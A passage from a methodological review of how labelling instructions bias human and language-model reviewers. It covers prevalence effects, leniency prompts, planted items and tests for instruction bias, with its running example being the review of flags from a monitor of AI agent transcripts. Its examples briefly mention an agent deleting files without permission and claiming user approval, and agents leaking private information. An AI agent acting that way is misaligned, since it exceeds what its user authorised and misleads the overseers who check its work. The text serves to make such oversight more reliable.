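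To check that the wording was responsible, Hansen and Søgaard collected 120 replies to an imagined question about films, 40 each for questions with "like", "love" and "prefer". People tended to repeat the verb they were given. The bias also affected a language model trained on the original conversations to recognise preferences. The model did up to 5.3 points worse when the researchers replaced "like" in the test sentences with a phrase of similar meaning.

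A second collection, of about 900 conversations about booking cinema tickets, gives weaker evidence than the paper suggests. Its two sets of guidelines listed the film, the city and the cinema in opposite orders.

| What came up first in the conversation | Guidelines listing the film first | Guidelines listing the cinema first |
|---|---|---|
| Film before city | 75% | 57% |
| Film before cinema | 88% | 86% |
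| City before cinema | 90% | 92% |

Hansen and Søgaard say the guidelines clearly influenced the structure of the conversations, but only the order of film and city changed much. The order of the other two pairs hardly changed, probably because people have a natural order for these things. Guidelines may similarly have little effect on flags that are obviously right or wrong, and more on doubtful ones.

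Examples in the guidelines seem to influence labellers especially strongly. Mihir Parmar and colleagues, in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 language benchmarks and found that crowd workers often copied patterns from the examples in their instructions. Tim Rädsch and colleagues (2023), in *Labelling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, found that adding example pictures to instructions for marking objects in medical images improved the labels substantially, while lengthening the written description did not.

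If labellers learn more from examples than from text, then three examples of false alarms could bias a review more than a sentence giving an error rate. Nobody has tested this on flags. The workers in Parmar's study and the assistants in Hansen and Søgaard's were writing new text, which leaves much more room for imitation than choosing between "real case" and "false alarm".

### Checking a label or producing one

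A person reviewing flags usually judges whether a proposed label is right instead of choosing a label themselves. Ding, Botzer and Weninger (2021), in *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth*, examined how much this difference matters in entity linking, the task of finding names in a text and connecting each to the correct Wikipedia page. They scored two programs in two ways on eight collections of documents.

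The usual way to measure the precision of a program's links is to compare them with links that people made earlier from scratch. Researchers tested an alternative in which paid workers looked at each link the program proposed and accepted it, replaced it with a better one or removed it. They collected 167,432 of these judgements for $6,520. Measured precision was nearly perfect when workers checked the program's links, but much lower when the researchers compared those links with the earlier labels.

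Ding and colleagues point to the default effect, people's tendency to accept the option in front of them. Accepting a link was also the least work, because replacing one meant searching for a better page. But their comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from this tendency, because two other things changed with the task:

- The comparison with earlier labels required an exact match. A program that marked a slightly different phrase, or chose a different but reasonable page, got no credit.
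- The earlier labels were incomplete. Depending on the collection, between 10% and 70% of the links that workers accepted were for names the earlier annotators had not marked, so a correct link could count as a false alarm.

In a shorter workshop version of the paper, Ding, Botzer and Weninger (2022) emphasize strict matching. That explanation is plausible, but to distinguish it from deference, researchers would have to plant wrong links among the right ones, like the wrong figures in the experiment by Beck and colleagues.

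The workers also agreed with one another much more than people usually do when labelling from scratch. Three workers judged each link that both programs and the earlier annotators had in common, and two or more of them rejected it in fewer than 5% of cases. This low rejection rate is weak evidence of accuracy, since these were probably the easiest links.

The ranking of the sources is more trustworthy than the nearly perfect scores. Workers checked the earlier human labels the same way they checked the programs' links, and often accepted a smaller share of the human labels. A general tendency to accept would raise all three scores by similar amounts, so it wouldn't explain why the programs scored higher. For the same reason, a team that asks reviewers to check flags can compare two detectors more reliably than it can measure the precision of either, as long as both detectors' wrong flags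 are equally easy to spot.

### How often real cases turn up

Labellers also form expectations from the items they see. In a study published in *JAMA* in 1996, Thomas Egglin and Alvan Feinstein asked six radiologists to look for blood clots in images of lung arteries. They placed the same 24 test images in two larger sets, one with clots in 60% of its images and the other with clots in 20%. The radiologists found more of the clots in the test images when they saw them in the 60% set, an effect Egglin and Feinstein called context bias.

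The same thing may happen in breast screening. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compares readings of the same 758 mammograms. Radiologists first read them during ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. Other radiologists then read them in a study where half the cases were cancers, both without help and with the results of an AI system. The last two columns show discrimination and criterion, calculated from the published error rates using the model from the previous section.

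| | Cancers flagged | Other exams flagged | All exams flagged | Discrimination (d′) | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screening | 64% | 4% | 34% | 2.0 | +0.67 |
| Study, no AI | 84% | 33% | 59% | 1.4 | −0.28 |
| Study, with AI | 78% | 15% | 46% | 1.8 | +0.13 |

The correct share is 50%, so the screening radiologists understated it by 16 points and the unaided study radiologists overstated it by 9 points. The two groups' criteria differ by 0.95, more than the shift of 0.75 assumed earlier.

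Prevalence can't explain all of that. The two groups were different people, and the drop in d′ shows that they also differed in how well they told cancers from other exams. A false alarm sends a healthy woman for further tests in ordinary screening but not in a study. The AI had been calibrated for ordinary screening and flagged only 36% of the exams, which may be why radiologists who saw its results flagged fewer.

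#### Randomised evidence on the prevalence effect

The prevalence effect is people's tendency to miss more real cases when they are rare and to raise more false alarms when they are common. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied it in people who classified images of white blood cells to identify blasts, which are cancerous. Experts had already established the right answers.

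The first analysis used existing data from two experiments with 96 students in total. Before each block of images, the students learned what share of the images were blasts, from 10% to 90%. As the share rose, students missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms. When 10% of the images were blasts, students missed 51% of the blasts on average.

The two error rates moved in opposite directions, which is good evidence of a criterion shift. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to telling labellers an error rate, although the figure described the images rather than the reliability of a detector. The stated share of blasts was also always true, so the effect could come from hearing the figure, from seeing so few blasts, or from both.

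Taking the majority of seven answers made misses slightly more frequent when the share was 10%, as happens whenever the typical labeller is wrong more often than right. Majority voting reduced both kinds of error at moderate shares.

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a commercial labelling platform, varying people's expectations independently of the images that needed labels. One image in three was a test image, after which the person learned the right answer. They randomly assigned people to see blasts in either 20% or 50% of the test images, while blasts made up 20% of the unlabelled images for everyone.

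People who saw more blasts among the test images missed fewer blasts among the unlabelled ones and raised more false alarms. The unlabelled images had the same share of blasts in both groups, so the test images must have shifted people's criterion for calling an image a blast. Blasts made up 30% of all the images one group saw and 20% of those the other group saw, which is not a very large difference.

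By contrast, Beck and colleagues found no lasting effect from making the first three AI suggestions all wrong or all right. Three suggestions may be too few to change an expectation, and nobody told participants which ones were wrong. People on the labelling platform, however, had to judge at least 200 images to qualify for a prize, and they were given the answer for about a third of those.

### Remedies, and what they do to a measured share

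Epping and colleagues tested three remedies: a balanced set of test images, asking for probabilities instead of yes or no, and recalibrating the probabilities afterwards. The recalibration turns a stated probability p into a corrected one, f:

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

The researchers fit α and β to the test images, whose answers they know. Changing α makes all the probabilities more or less extreme, while changing β moves them all towards "yes" or "no", much like a change of criterion.

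When blasts made up 20% of the test images, recalibrating each person's answers separately raised the individual miss rate from 35–40% to 58%. Also recalibrating the average of nine people's answers solved the problem. These averages had been much too low. About three quarters of the images with an average between 0.29 and 0.43 were blasts, but a cut-off of 0.5 classified them all as healthy. Recalibration raised most of them above the cut-off.

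The next table shows how these errors would change a measured share when the true share is 20%. The last column is calculated from the error rates.

| Labels, with 20% blasts among the test images | Blasts missed | False alarms | Share labelled as blasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 35–40% | 10–15% | 20–25% |
| Majority of nine people | 28% | under 3% | 14–17% |
| Average of nine, recalibrated | 9% | 3% | 21% |

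Individual labels give about the right share of blasts even though they miss more than a third of them, because false alarms offset the misses. The majority vote has far fewer errors of both kinds but gives a worse estimate, because it removes most of the false alarms and leaves many of the misses. If a detector's true precision were 20%, a team using the majority vote would report about 15%.

Balanced test images can have the opposite drawback. Epping and colleagues wanted to catch more rare cases. Equal error rates on real and false cases help with that, but they inflate the measured share of real cases when those are rare. If labellers missed 20% of the real cases and accepted 20% of the false ones, a true share of 20% would be measured as 32%.

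Recalibration is better suited to measuring precision, but it depends on positives being as common among the test items as among the unlabelled ones, as blasts were in the table. A team can't deliberately match that share for flags, because it doesn't yet know how many of them are real. It can instead have experts label a random sample of the flags and use those as the test items, since a random sample will have about the right share.

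### When blinding makes real cases rare

Mixing unflagged items into a batch keeps labellers from knowing which items the detector flagged, but it also lowers the share of real cases. In the running example, about 94 of 300 randomly sampled flagged transcripts are bad, or 31%. If the team adds 600 unflagged transcripts to blind the labellers and estimate recall, the share falls to about 10%.

Epping's students missed half the blasts at that share. If labellers missed 51% of the bad transcripts, they would find about 46 of the 94, and the measured precision would be 15%, or higher if they also mistook some false alarms for bad transcripts. The loss would probably be smaller in practice, because the students knew the share in advance and the labellers would have to discover it. Recall would suffer too, since labellers who expect almost no bad transcripts could overlook the one or two among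 the unflagged ones.

Adding 100 unflagged transcripts instead of 600 raises the share of bad transcripts to about 24%, but labellers who learn how the team built the batch can then guess that any given item was flagged and be right three times in four. The team could also add transcripts it already knows to be bad. However, it would need about 270 of them to bring the batch of 900 back to 31%, and a team that is still measuring precision doesn't know to aim for 31%.

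The team can estimate how many real cases the labellers miss by hiding a smaller number of known cases in the batch. If it hides 50 and the labellers reject 25, their sensitivity is about 50%, with a Wilson interval of 37% to 63%. If the planted cases are as hard to recognise as the real ones, the team can use this sensitivity and the labellers' specificity in Rogan and Gladen's correction.

The evidence that labellers miss more cases when cases are rare is stronger than the evidence that seeing a detector's verdict biases their labels, at least in the clinical studies. Blinding is still worthwhile, but a team shouldn't mix its flagged items with many times as many unflagged ones. It should also keep the ratio of flagged to unflagged items the same whenever it compares two detectors, or it may mistake a change in its labellers' criterion for a change in precision.

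## Experiments on language models used as labellers

Detectors often raise more flags than people can read, so teams increasingly use language models to review them. In software security, for example, static analysers, which search code for flaws without running it, raise so many false alarms that some developers stop using them. *LLM-Driven SAST-Genius* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to review warnings from the analyser Semgrep. In the paper's own test, the system cut false positives from 225 to 20. That figure alone doesn't show that the model can tell real flaws from false alarms, because a model that dismissed every warning would have cut false positives to zero.

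A model's prompt is its labelling instruction. *ZeroFalse* (2025) compares a short prompt, containing the warning and some nearby code, with a longer one that adds a checklist and the path the data takes through the program. These prompts differ in evidence as well as wording, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording. To do that, researchers have to keep the item and the evidence the same and change only the instructions. This is easier with models than with people, because a model can label the same item under both wordings without remembering its first answer.

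None of the following experiments told a model that most of a detector's flags were wrong, although some came close. Most of the experiments used items with known answers.

### Prompts that mention false alarms

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, asked eight models whether C and C++ functions were vulnerable. They used 435 functions with a known flaw and 435 harmless counterparts. They began one prompt by telling the model that recognising safe code "prevents unnecessary delays from false alarms". In another, they warned that missing a flaw could lead to a security breach. In a separate test, they told the model that an automated analysis had marked the function either "VULNERABLE" or "SAFE", regardless of whether it had a flaw.

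For each model and prompt, the table gives the percentage of functions flagged with the alarming version minus the percentage flagged with the reassuring version.

| Model | Breach warning: flawed code | Breach warning: harmless code | "VULNERABLE" verdict: flawed code | "VULNERABLE" verdict: harmless code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 4 | +36 | +31 | +9 | +9 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | +35 | +37 | +41 | +45 |
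| DeepSeek V3.1 | +20 | +23 | +25 | +20 |
| Qwen3 Coder | +26 | +30 | +28 | +24 |
| Mistral Small 3 | +30 | +27 | −9 | −14 |
| GPT-5.2 | +21 | +22 | −9 | −11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +14 | +19 | +28 | +32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +20 | +21 | +4 | +5 |

The sentence about false alarms caused nearly all of the first effect. It lowered detection of flawed code by an average of 25 points compared with a neutral prompt, while the breach warning barely changed detection.

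On average, the models flagged about 25 percentage points less of the flawed code and 26 points less of the harmless code when given the false-alarm sentence than when given the breach warning. If they responded the same way when reviewing a detector's flags, switching from the warning to the false-alarm sentence would lower the detector's measured precision by about 25 points, whatever its true precision.

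The two rates may have moved together because the models could barely do the task. Only 49% to 55% of the functions they flagged were flawed, and guessing would give 50%. If a labeller can't tell real cases from false ones, any instruction that changes how many it accepts will change both rates equally. With better labellers, the two rates would probably change by different amounts. In the earlier model with d′ = 2, presuming error lowered the acceptance rate by 24 points for real cases and 12 points for false alarms.

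When one prompt attributed the code to a security expert, GPT-5.2 correctly flagged nine flawed functions that it had passed under two other prompts, but it identified the real flaw in only two of the nine.

The share of flawed functions that models found was about 20 points higher when they were asked to identify violations of coding guidelines than when asked to verify that the code followed them. These two instructions differ in much the same way as "confirm the violations" and "find the false positives" do in a review of flags.

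The results with prior verdicts show why teams should hide the detector's output from models as well as people. Six models moved towards the verdict they were shown, but GPT-5.2 and Mistral moved away from it. Mistral moved towards a milder version, which said only whether the code had passed earlier checks. A team therefore can't assume that a model will follow a detector's verdict, or that a small change in wording won't reverse the bias. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) uses both weak and strong suggestions that code is flawed or safe, so it can test whether firmer wording has a larger effect.

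### An explicit instruction to be lenient

*Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) used mathematical solutions whose steps people had already checked: 929 correct ones, where any reported error is a false alarm, and 929 with known errors. The second set makes it possible to distinguish a change in how readily the verifier reports errors (its criterion) from a change in how well it tells correct solutions from incorrect ones (its discrimination).

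One prompt told the models that such solutions "very rarely contain subtle errors" and that reviewers are criticised far more for reporting a harmless error than for missing a real one. The prompt's effect could come from either the stated error rate or the warning about criticism.

The next table shows the results for three models, with 95% intervals in brackets. Its last two rows come from a second experiment, described below.

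| | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Ministral-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms with the basic prompt | 18.5% | 23.2% | 69.1% |
| Change with the leniency prompt, in points | −4.1 (−6.2 to −2.3) | −1.8 (−3.7 to +0.1) | −13.9 (−16.9 to −11.1) |
| Change after an earlier audit and repair, range over five wordings | −2.8 to −4.0 | −3.6 to −6.4 | −6.3 to −11.5 |
| Real errors detected, before and after | 90.8%, 90.5% | 90.1%, 88.5% | 96.9%, 95.7% |

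The interval for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B includes zero, so the leniency prompt's effect on that model is not established. The strictness prompt raised its false alarms by 12.3 points, but a plain restatement that Mazaheri and Mazaheri used as a control also raised them, by 6.8 points. Measured against that control, which may be the fairer baseline, leniency lowered false alarms by about 8.5 points and strictness raised them by 5.5. With either baseline, false alarms differed by 14 points between the leniency and strictness prompts.

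The effect on measured precision could be large. If a detector's flags were all wrong and the model reviewing them accepted them as often as Ministral reported errors in correct solutions, the measured precision would be about 69% with the basic prompt and 55% with the leniency prompt, instead of zero.

Two other models, both from the Gemma family, did not respond clearly to the leniency prompt, the strictness prompt or the restatement. Mazaheri and Mazaheri had planned to exclude such models because they wanted to study labellers whose false-alarm rates could change. The table therefore includes only the three of the five models that responded clearly, and their average would overstate the effect on models in general.

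#### An earlier audit in the same conversation

The second experiment tested whether a model's previous work could shift its labels without any instruction to be lenient. Before judging a new solution, each model received a record of itself checking a different solution and then producing a corrected version. In the comparison condition, it instead received an exchange of the same length in which it had only restated a problem. Both conditions used the same new solution and the same request to check it.

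Mazaheri and Mazaheri repeated this with five wordings of the request. False alarms fell in all 15 combinations of model and wording, by 2.8 to 11.5 points. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the earlier audit had a larger effect than the explicit request for leniency.

The solutions with known errors showed that this was mainly a change of criterion. In all 15 combinations, the models required more evidence before reporting an error, and the change was statistically significant in 13 after correction for multiple tests. No combination showed a significant gain in discrimination. For Ministral, the published rates imply that d′ rose from 1.37 to 1.40 and the criterion from −1.18 to −1.02.

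Discrimination could have improved slightly without the test detecting it. The estimated change was positive in 13 of the 15 combinations, and the test for discrimination was only half as sensitive as the test for the criterion.

The shift helped these models because they had been reporting errors too often. One researcher examined 50 of Ministral's original false alarms and judged 41 to be wrong, eight to be defensible under a stricter reading, and one to be the result of a probable mistake in the human label. The same shift would do harm on a task where the model was already missing many real cases.

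The effect also persisted when the two Qwen models could reason at length before answering. Reasoning cut their false-alarm rates to about 6%, and the earlier audit lowered them by a further 1.1 to 1.3 points, a proportional reduction similar to the one without reasoning.

Testing five wordings was necessary because the results depended on the wording. An earlier audit followed by a restatement instead of a repair had a clear effect on only one of the three models under the main wording, but in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and wording. Mazaheri and Mazaheri also cite JudgeSense, a benchmark by Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) that measures how sensitive model judges are to paraphrase. A team that compares one sceptical prompt with one neutral prompt may therefore be measuring the effect of incidental phrasing rather than of scepticism.

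These results come from mathematics, where most disputed steps have a definite answer, and from models with openly available weights. The models also looked for errors themselves rather than judging a detector's flags. For one of the excluded Gemma models, the earlier audit slightly raised false alarms instead of lowering them.

### Labelling many items in one conversation

A team can save money by having a model label a whole batch in one conversation, but earlier labels may then affect later ones. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested twelve models on reviewing code, moderating content and judging whether meals were healthy. Each test item came either first in a conversation or after 5 to 50 others, whose answers were mostly "yes" or mostly "no".

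The earlier answers changed the chance of a "no" by about five percentage points on average. The effect was about twice as large for items that the model had labelled inconsistently on its own as for items it had always labelled the same way. Five earlier answers had as much effect as fifty.

Temkit describes this as drift towards the earlier answers. If so, a model that rejects the first few flags in a batch could become more likely to reject the rest, and the measured precision would depend on the order of the flags. But the published scores are hard to interpret. Under the paper's formula, a positive score means a shift towards the earlier answers, yet the average score is −0.054. About 7% of responses also couldn't be read as "yes" or "no", and the effect would nearly disappear under the least favourable assumption about those responses.

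Mazaheri and Mazaheri found the opposite effect to the one Temkit describes. On Ministral, an earlier audit that had found an error lowered later false alarms by 4 to 6 points more than an ordinary audit did. The studies differ too much in design to show which result would apply to a batch of flags. Temkit recommends starting a new conversation for each item, which is a simple remedy for both problems.

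### Claims about the item itself

Labellers may also see a specific claim about the item, such as the detector's explanation or an answer key. These claims can affect labels much more than a presumption about the detector, which isn't specific to any particular flag.

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) gave models written solutions to difficult physics questions and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. The prompt included a final answer labelled as known to be correct. For 50 sound solutions, the researchers replaced that answer with a wrong one. The share of these solutions that the models flagged as containing an error rose by 58 percentage points (interval 45 to 70), averaged across seven models.

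In 165 of 199 newly flagged cases, the models marked a step in the middle of the solution as wrong, rather than just reporting that the final answers differed. The reference labels contained no error at those steps. A specific, plausible reason for a label is therefore weak evidence that the label is right. This is a particular concern when a prompt requires the model to explain why a flag is wrong.

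Conversely, models missed real errors when given a false answer key that matched a solution's wrong conclusion. The flagging rate was 66 points lower than with the true answer and 39 points lower than with no answer. In 177 cases, a model had pinpointed the first error without an answer key, but it passed the solution in 98 of those cases when given the false key.

It is reasonable for a model to use an answer key it has been told to trust. The experiment shows how strongly a false claim can affect labels, but it doesn't measure the effect of a general warning about a detector. False keys also occur outside experiments. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 published answers and judged 16 to be incorrect or physically unsound.

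#### Alarms and assurances

Models accept some claims more readily than others. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models notes that appeared to come from a static analyser. The notes contained false claims, either that a safety check was missing from repaired code or that one was present in vulnerable code.

The false alarms often led the models to look for the supposedly missing check and find it. The model deepseek-chat disputed a false alarm in 80% of its answers but a false assurance in 28%. Compared with true notes about the same operations, false alarms raised its accuracy on repaired code from 67% to 79%. False assurances lowered its detection of vulnerable code from 75% to 64%. Liu and Gao then tested seven new models and again found that, on average, false assurances shifted verdicts more than false alarms did.

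This suggests that an innocent explanation could mislead a model reviewing flags more than an accusation could. If a transcript includes the agent's claim that its user had approved a deletion, the model may accept the claim without looking for the approval. A prompt that gives such explanations as examples could have a similar effect.

Asking a labeller to check more can also bias the result. When Liu and Gao had deepseek-chat verify each note separately, it rejected 79% of the false alarms but also 45% of the true ones. It confirmed 31% of the true alarms and was unsure about the rest. If it judged a detector's flags at the same rates and every flag were right, the measured precision would be between 31% and 55%, depending on how unclear flags are counted.

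Liu and Gao also tried presenting assurances as claims that still needed checking. In the first set of functions, this raised accuracy under false assurances from 64% to 82%. But they had chosen this approach as the best of four on those same functions. On new functions, accuracy rose from 38% to 45%, which was not statistically significant. Checking the notes in a separate step and showing the results did better in a final test, raising deepseek-chat's accuracy from 54% to 66%. A second model improved by half as much, which could have been due to chance.

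#### When the evidence is missing

A better question can't make up for facts the labeller doesn't have. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) examined an archive search tool that reported "Found 20 document(s)" when 4,772 documents matched and it had returned only the first 20. In a test of this and similar defects, models accepted false answers based on the incomplete output in all 90 judgements. They rejected the same answers all 90 times when the output stated its limits.

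Jeffries then varied the question as well as the evidence for 46 false answers that agents had written. The table shows how often the models accepted these answers.

| Question | Original output only | With the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it supported?" | 96% | 61% |
| "Is it correct?" | 98% | 0% |

The prompt's wording made almost no difference until the models had the facts. Agent transcripts are full of tool output, so a team could wrongly conclude that wording doesn't affect its labellers when they lack the evidence to give a different answer.

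### Models that accept too many flags

Neutral prompts don't guarantee balanced labels. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check comments that language models had written about students' faulty Python programs. Most of these comments point out a mistake in the code, so checking them is much like reviewing a detector's flags. Human experts had also labelled the comments written by six of the models.

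The judges generally accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. These errors had a limited effect on most of the precision estimates, because 87% to 95% of the comments were valid. A judge that accepted 96% of valid comments and rejected 25% of invalid ones would measure a true precision of 93% as 95%, but it would measure the running example's 31% as 82%, and a true precision of 10% as 77%.

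Voting didn't solve the problem, because the judges tended to make the same mistake. A majority vote of the 14 judges rejected only 19% of invalid comments. Rejecting a comment whenever at least four judges objected raised that to 31%. Jain and colleagues got the best precision estimates by using human labels to correct for each judge's error rates, which reduced the largest error to 1.2 points.

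Some models accept too many items and others reject too many, so no single sceptical prompt could correct them all. In the physics experiment by Yeadon and colleagues, 45% of the solutions contained an error. Without an answer key, DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 95% of all the solutions and Grok 4.3 flagged 28%.

Asking a model to review its own answers can shift its labels in one direction, even if the wording of the request favours neither. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) compares ways of having models decide which computer security alerts to escalate to an analyst. Self-Refine, which has a model criticise and revise its own answer, changed 73 dismissals to escalations and raised false positives from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification, which has the model write and answer questions that test its first answer, changed 79 escalations to dismissals and cut the number of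 real attacks caught from 121 to 67.

### What carries over to people

The experiments on models support the same basic account as those on people. Many of the models accepted fewer cases, both real and false, when a prompt encouraged leniency, much as the students in the study by Epping and colleagues did when they expected real cases to be rare. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that a presumption instruction will shift human labellers' criterion too.

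Among five models given the same leniency prompt, the shift ranged from no clear effect to 14 points, and some models reacted against a verdict that others followed. The size of the shift in one model therefore can't be assumed to hold for another, and there is no reason to expect human labellers to match the average.

The effect may also last longer in models. In the experiments by Mayer and colleagues, the effect of a description faded with experience. A model that starts a new conversation for every flag gains no experience. This keeps earlier labels from influencing later ones, but it also leaves the prompt's bias in all of them.

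People may also differ more in how they interpret an instruction. Some may ignore a remark that most flags are false, while others apply it to every doubtful case. Ten labels from one model come from the same training and the same prompt, so they can't replace ten independent labellers.

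## Testing a labelling study for instruction bias and reporting it

The effect of a presumption instruction varies between labellers, so a team has to test its own labellers on its own flags. It can hide flags with known answers in the batch, give randomly chosen labellers different instructions, or reverse the presumption and see how much the measured precision changes.

### Planting flags with known answers

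A planted item is one whose correct label the team knows and the labellers don't. For agent transcripts, planted items could be flags that experts have already checked against the server logs. The team needs to plant both real cases and false alarms.

Suppose it hides 50 of each among the ordinary flags, 70% of which are real. The first two rows of the table use the earlier model with d′ = 2. The labellers in the third row have neutral instructions but can hardly tell real cases from false alarms.

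| Labellers | Planted real cases accepted | Planted false alarms accepted | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral instructions | 42 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 64% |
| Instructions that presume error | 30 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 43% |
| Neutral instructions, poor discrimination | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 54% |

Planted real cases alone wouldn't distinguish the last two groups, because both accept 30. Using only planted false alarms would be even less useful, since a labeller who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

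With these results, Rogan and Gladen's correction brings the 43% back to 70%. But with 300 ordinary labels, the margin of error is about 20 points either way, mostly because there were only 50 planted real cases. A hundred planted items can therefore reveal a badly shifted criterion, but they are too few to correct the estimate reliably. Relabelling the flags under neutral instructions would usually be a better use of time.

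Planted items are often too easy, because a team can be sure of the answer only when the evidence is clear, and clear evidence also makes an item easy to label. In *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), two outside annotators judged whether AI agents revealed private information after a program had removed forbidden phrases from the notes the agents worked from. Both annotators labelled all six planted items correctly, yet they disagreed about 27 of the 130 ordinary outputs (kappa 0.39). If each output has a correct label, their average error rate on those outputs was at least 10%. Six items are also very few, since a labeller who is wrong 39% of the time still has a 5% chance of getting all six right.

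The team can make harder false alarms by editing real cases. For example, they can take a transcript in which an agent deleted files without permission and add an earlier message from the user allowing the deletion. The edited transcript looks almost exactly like a real case. No labeller should see both versions. The team can also have experts decide the correct labels for a random sample of flags, including the difficult ones, and plant the whole sample.

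A team should leave planted items out of its published results. Wang and colleagues say they excluded their six, but the 80.1% agreement they report fits 109 of 136 items better than 103 of 130 (79.2%), so they seem to have counted the six easy items after all. Planting also changes how common real cases are in the batch, so a team should plant the same mix whenever it compares two sets of labels.

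### Randomly assigning the wording

To measure the effect of a particular wording, a team can randomly assign its labellers to two groups. One group gets the neutral instructions and the other gets the presuming ones, and both read flags drawn at random from the same pool. Nothing else should differ, because if one group also gets a new definition or better examples, the team can't separate the effect of those changes from the effect of the wording.

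The number of flags depends on how small a shift the team wants to detect. If the two groups would accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the flags, and p̄ is the average of the two, each group needs about

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level.

| Measured precision in the two groups | Flags per group |
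|---|---|
| 64% and 43% | about 90 |
| 64% and 54% | about 380 |
| 64% and 59% | about 1,490 |

These figures treat every label as independent, which is too optimistic when each person labels many flags. If each wording has a single labeller who reads all 90 flags, the team can't separate the effect of the wording from the difference between the two people. With m flags per labeller, the required number of flags grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the share of the variation in labels that comes from differences between labellers. For 30 flags each and a ρ of 5%, the factor is 2.45, so each group needs about 220 flags instead of 90, and eight labellers to read them.

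*In Search of Ambiguity*, an experiment on labelling images, is one of the closest precedents for testing how instructions affect labels. It compared five versions of the instructions, with nine workers for each. The versions differed in their examples, not in what they assumed about a detector, but the same design would work for labelling a detector's flags.

The test needs far fewer flags when the labeller is a model, because a model can label every flag under both wordings. If its answers were perfectly repeatable and the presuming wording only turned acceptances into rejections, about 40 flags would be enough to detect the shift from 64% to 43%. The team should still try several paraphrases of each wording, as Mazaheri and Mazaheri did.

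A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the wording is harmless. With 90 flags per group and no difference at all between them, the 95% interval would still include shifts of up to 14 points in either direction, so the team should publish the interval.

Random assignment shows how much the wording of the instructions changes the labels, but not which labels are more accurate. Including the same items, whose correct labels are known, in both groups would help determine that.

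### Reversing the presumption

Researchers can give a third group instructions that lean the other way, such as "about 90% of these flags are correct" instead of "about 90% of these flags are false alarms". In the earlier model, the false-alarm wording gave an estimated precision of 43% and the opposite wording gave 79%, while the true precision was 70%.

Comparing the two slanted wordings directly also takes fewer labels. The gap between them is 36 points, so about 28 flags per group are enough if the labels are independent. A team that wants to know whether wording affects its labels at all could start with this comparison.

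The range isn't a confidence interval, and it can miss the true precision. Suppose the labellers have a very strong tendency to approve flags, with a criterion of −1.2 under neutral wording. Shifting the criterion by 0.75 in each direction gives measured precisions of 74% and 95%, both above the true 70%. The same problem arises if the transcripts lack the evidence that would show a flag to be wrong.

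The midpoint is no better as an estimate. Halfway between 43% and 79% is 61%, which is further from the truth than the 64% from neutral instructions. Two instructions with mirrored wording may also differ in strength. The range does show how much the precision figure depends on doubtful flags. If reversing the presumption moves the figure by 3 points, most flags are probably clear to these labellers. If it moves the figure by 36 points, the definition or the evidence should be improved before anyone relies on the result.

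### Rewriting a biased instruction

The left column below is an invented instruction for reviewing flagged agent transcripts.

| Biased | Neutral |
|---|---|
| "You are reviewing false positives from our misconduct monitor." | "You are reading records of tasks that AI agents carried out." |
| "The monitor is oversensitive, and most of its flags are wrong." | (Delete.) |
| "Decide whether the monitor was right to flag the transcript." | "Decide whether the agent did anything its user had not authorised." |
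| "A violation is something serious enough to justify an alert." | "An action is unauthorised if the user forbade it, or if it went beyond the task and nothing the user wrote allowed it." |
| "Mark a false alarm unless the transcript proves a violation." | "Answer yes, no or unclear. Choose 'unclear' if the transcript doesn't settle the question." |
| "If you confirm a violation, explain why there is no innocent explanation." | "Whether you answer yes or no, quote the action that mattered most and the user's words that decide the question." |
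| "Here are three flags that turned out to be wrong." | "Here are two transcripts where the answer is yes, two where it is no and one where it is unclear." |

The second line has no neutral version. Even "some of these flags are right and some are wrong" would tell labellers that they are checking a detector, which they don't need to know to decide what an agent did.

The fourth line also changes which violations count, because "serious enough to justify an alert" excludes minor ones and the new definition includes them. The two instructions would therefore give different precisions even if neither influenced the labellers' criterion. To measure the effect of the presumption, a team should use the new definition in both versions and vary the other lines.

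Requiring a quotation for both answers makes them about equally demanding. When two labellers disagree, an adjudicator can also check their quotations, which often show whether one of them missed a message or they read the same message differently.

The rewrite removes only the bias that the team itself introduced. Finding the rest still requires planted items or expert labels.

### A worked case: sound arguments that look like fallacies

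Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) used several of these safeguards in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*. They suspected that fallacy detectors react to the pattern of an argument, whether or not the arguer has misused it. For example, citing either a climatologist or a talk-show host on climate change is an appeal to authority, but only citing the talk-show host is a fallacy. Existing test sets hardly test this difference. Two annotators found that only 3 of 183 items labelled as free of fallacies were sound arguments following the same pattern as a fallacy.

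The researchers had one language model write several hundred such arguments and another discard the faulty ones. A classifier flagged 16.6% of the fallacy-free items in a collection of news comments and 58.9% of the new arguments based on that collection. The flags on the new arguments are false alarms only if those arguments are sound, so the finding depended on the labels.

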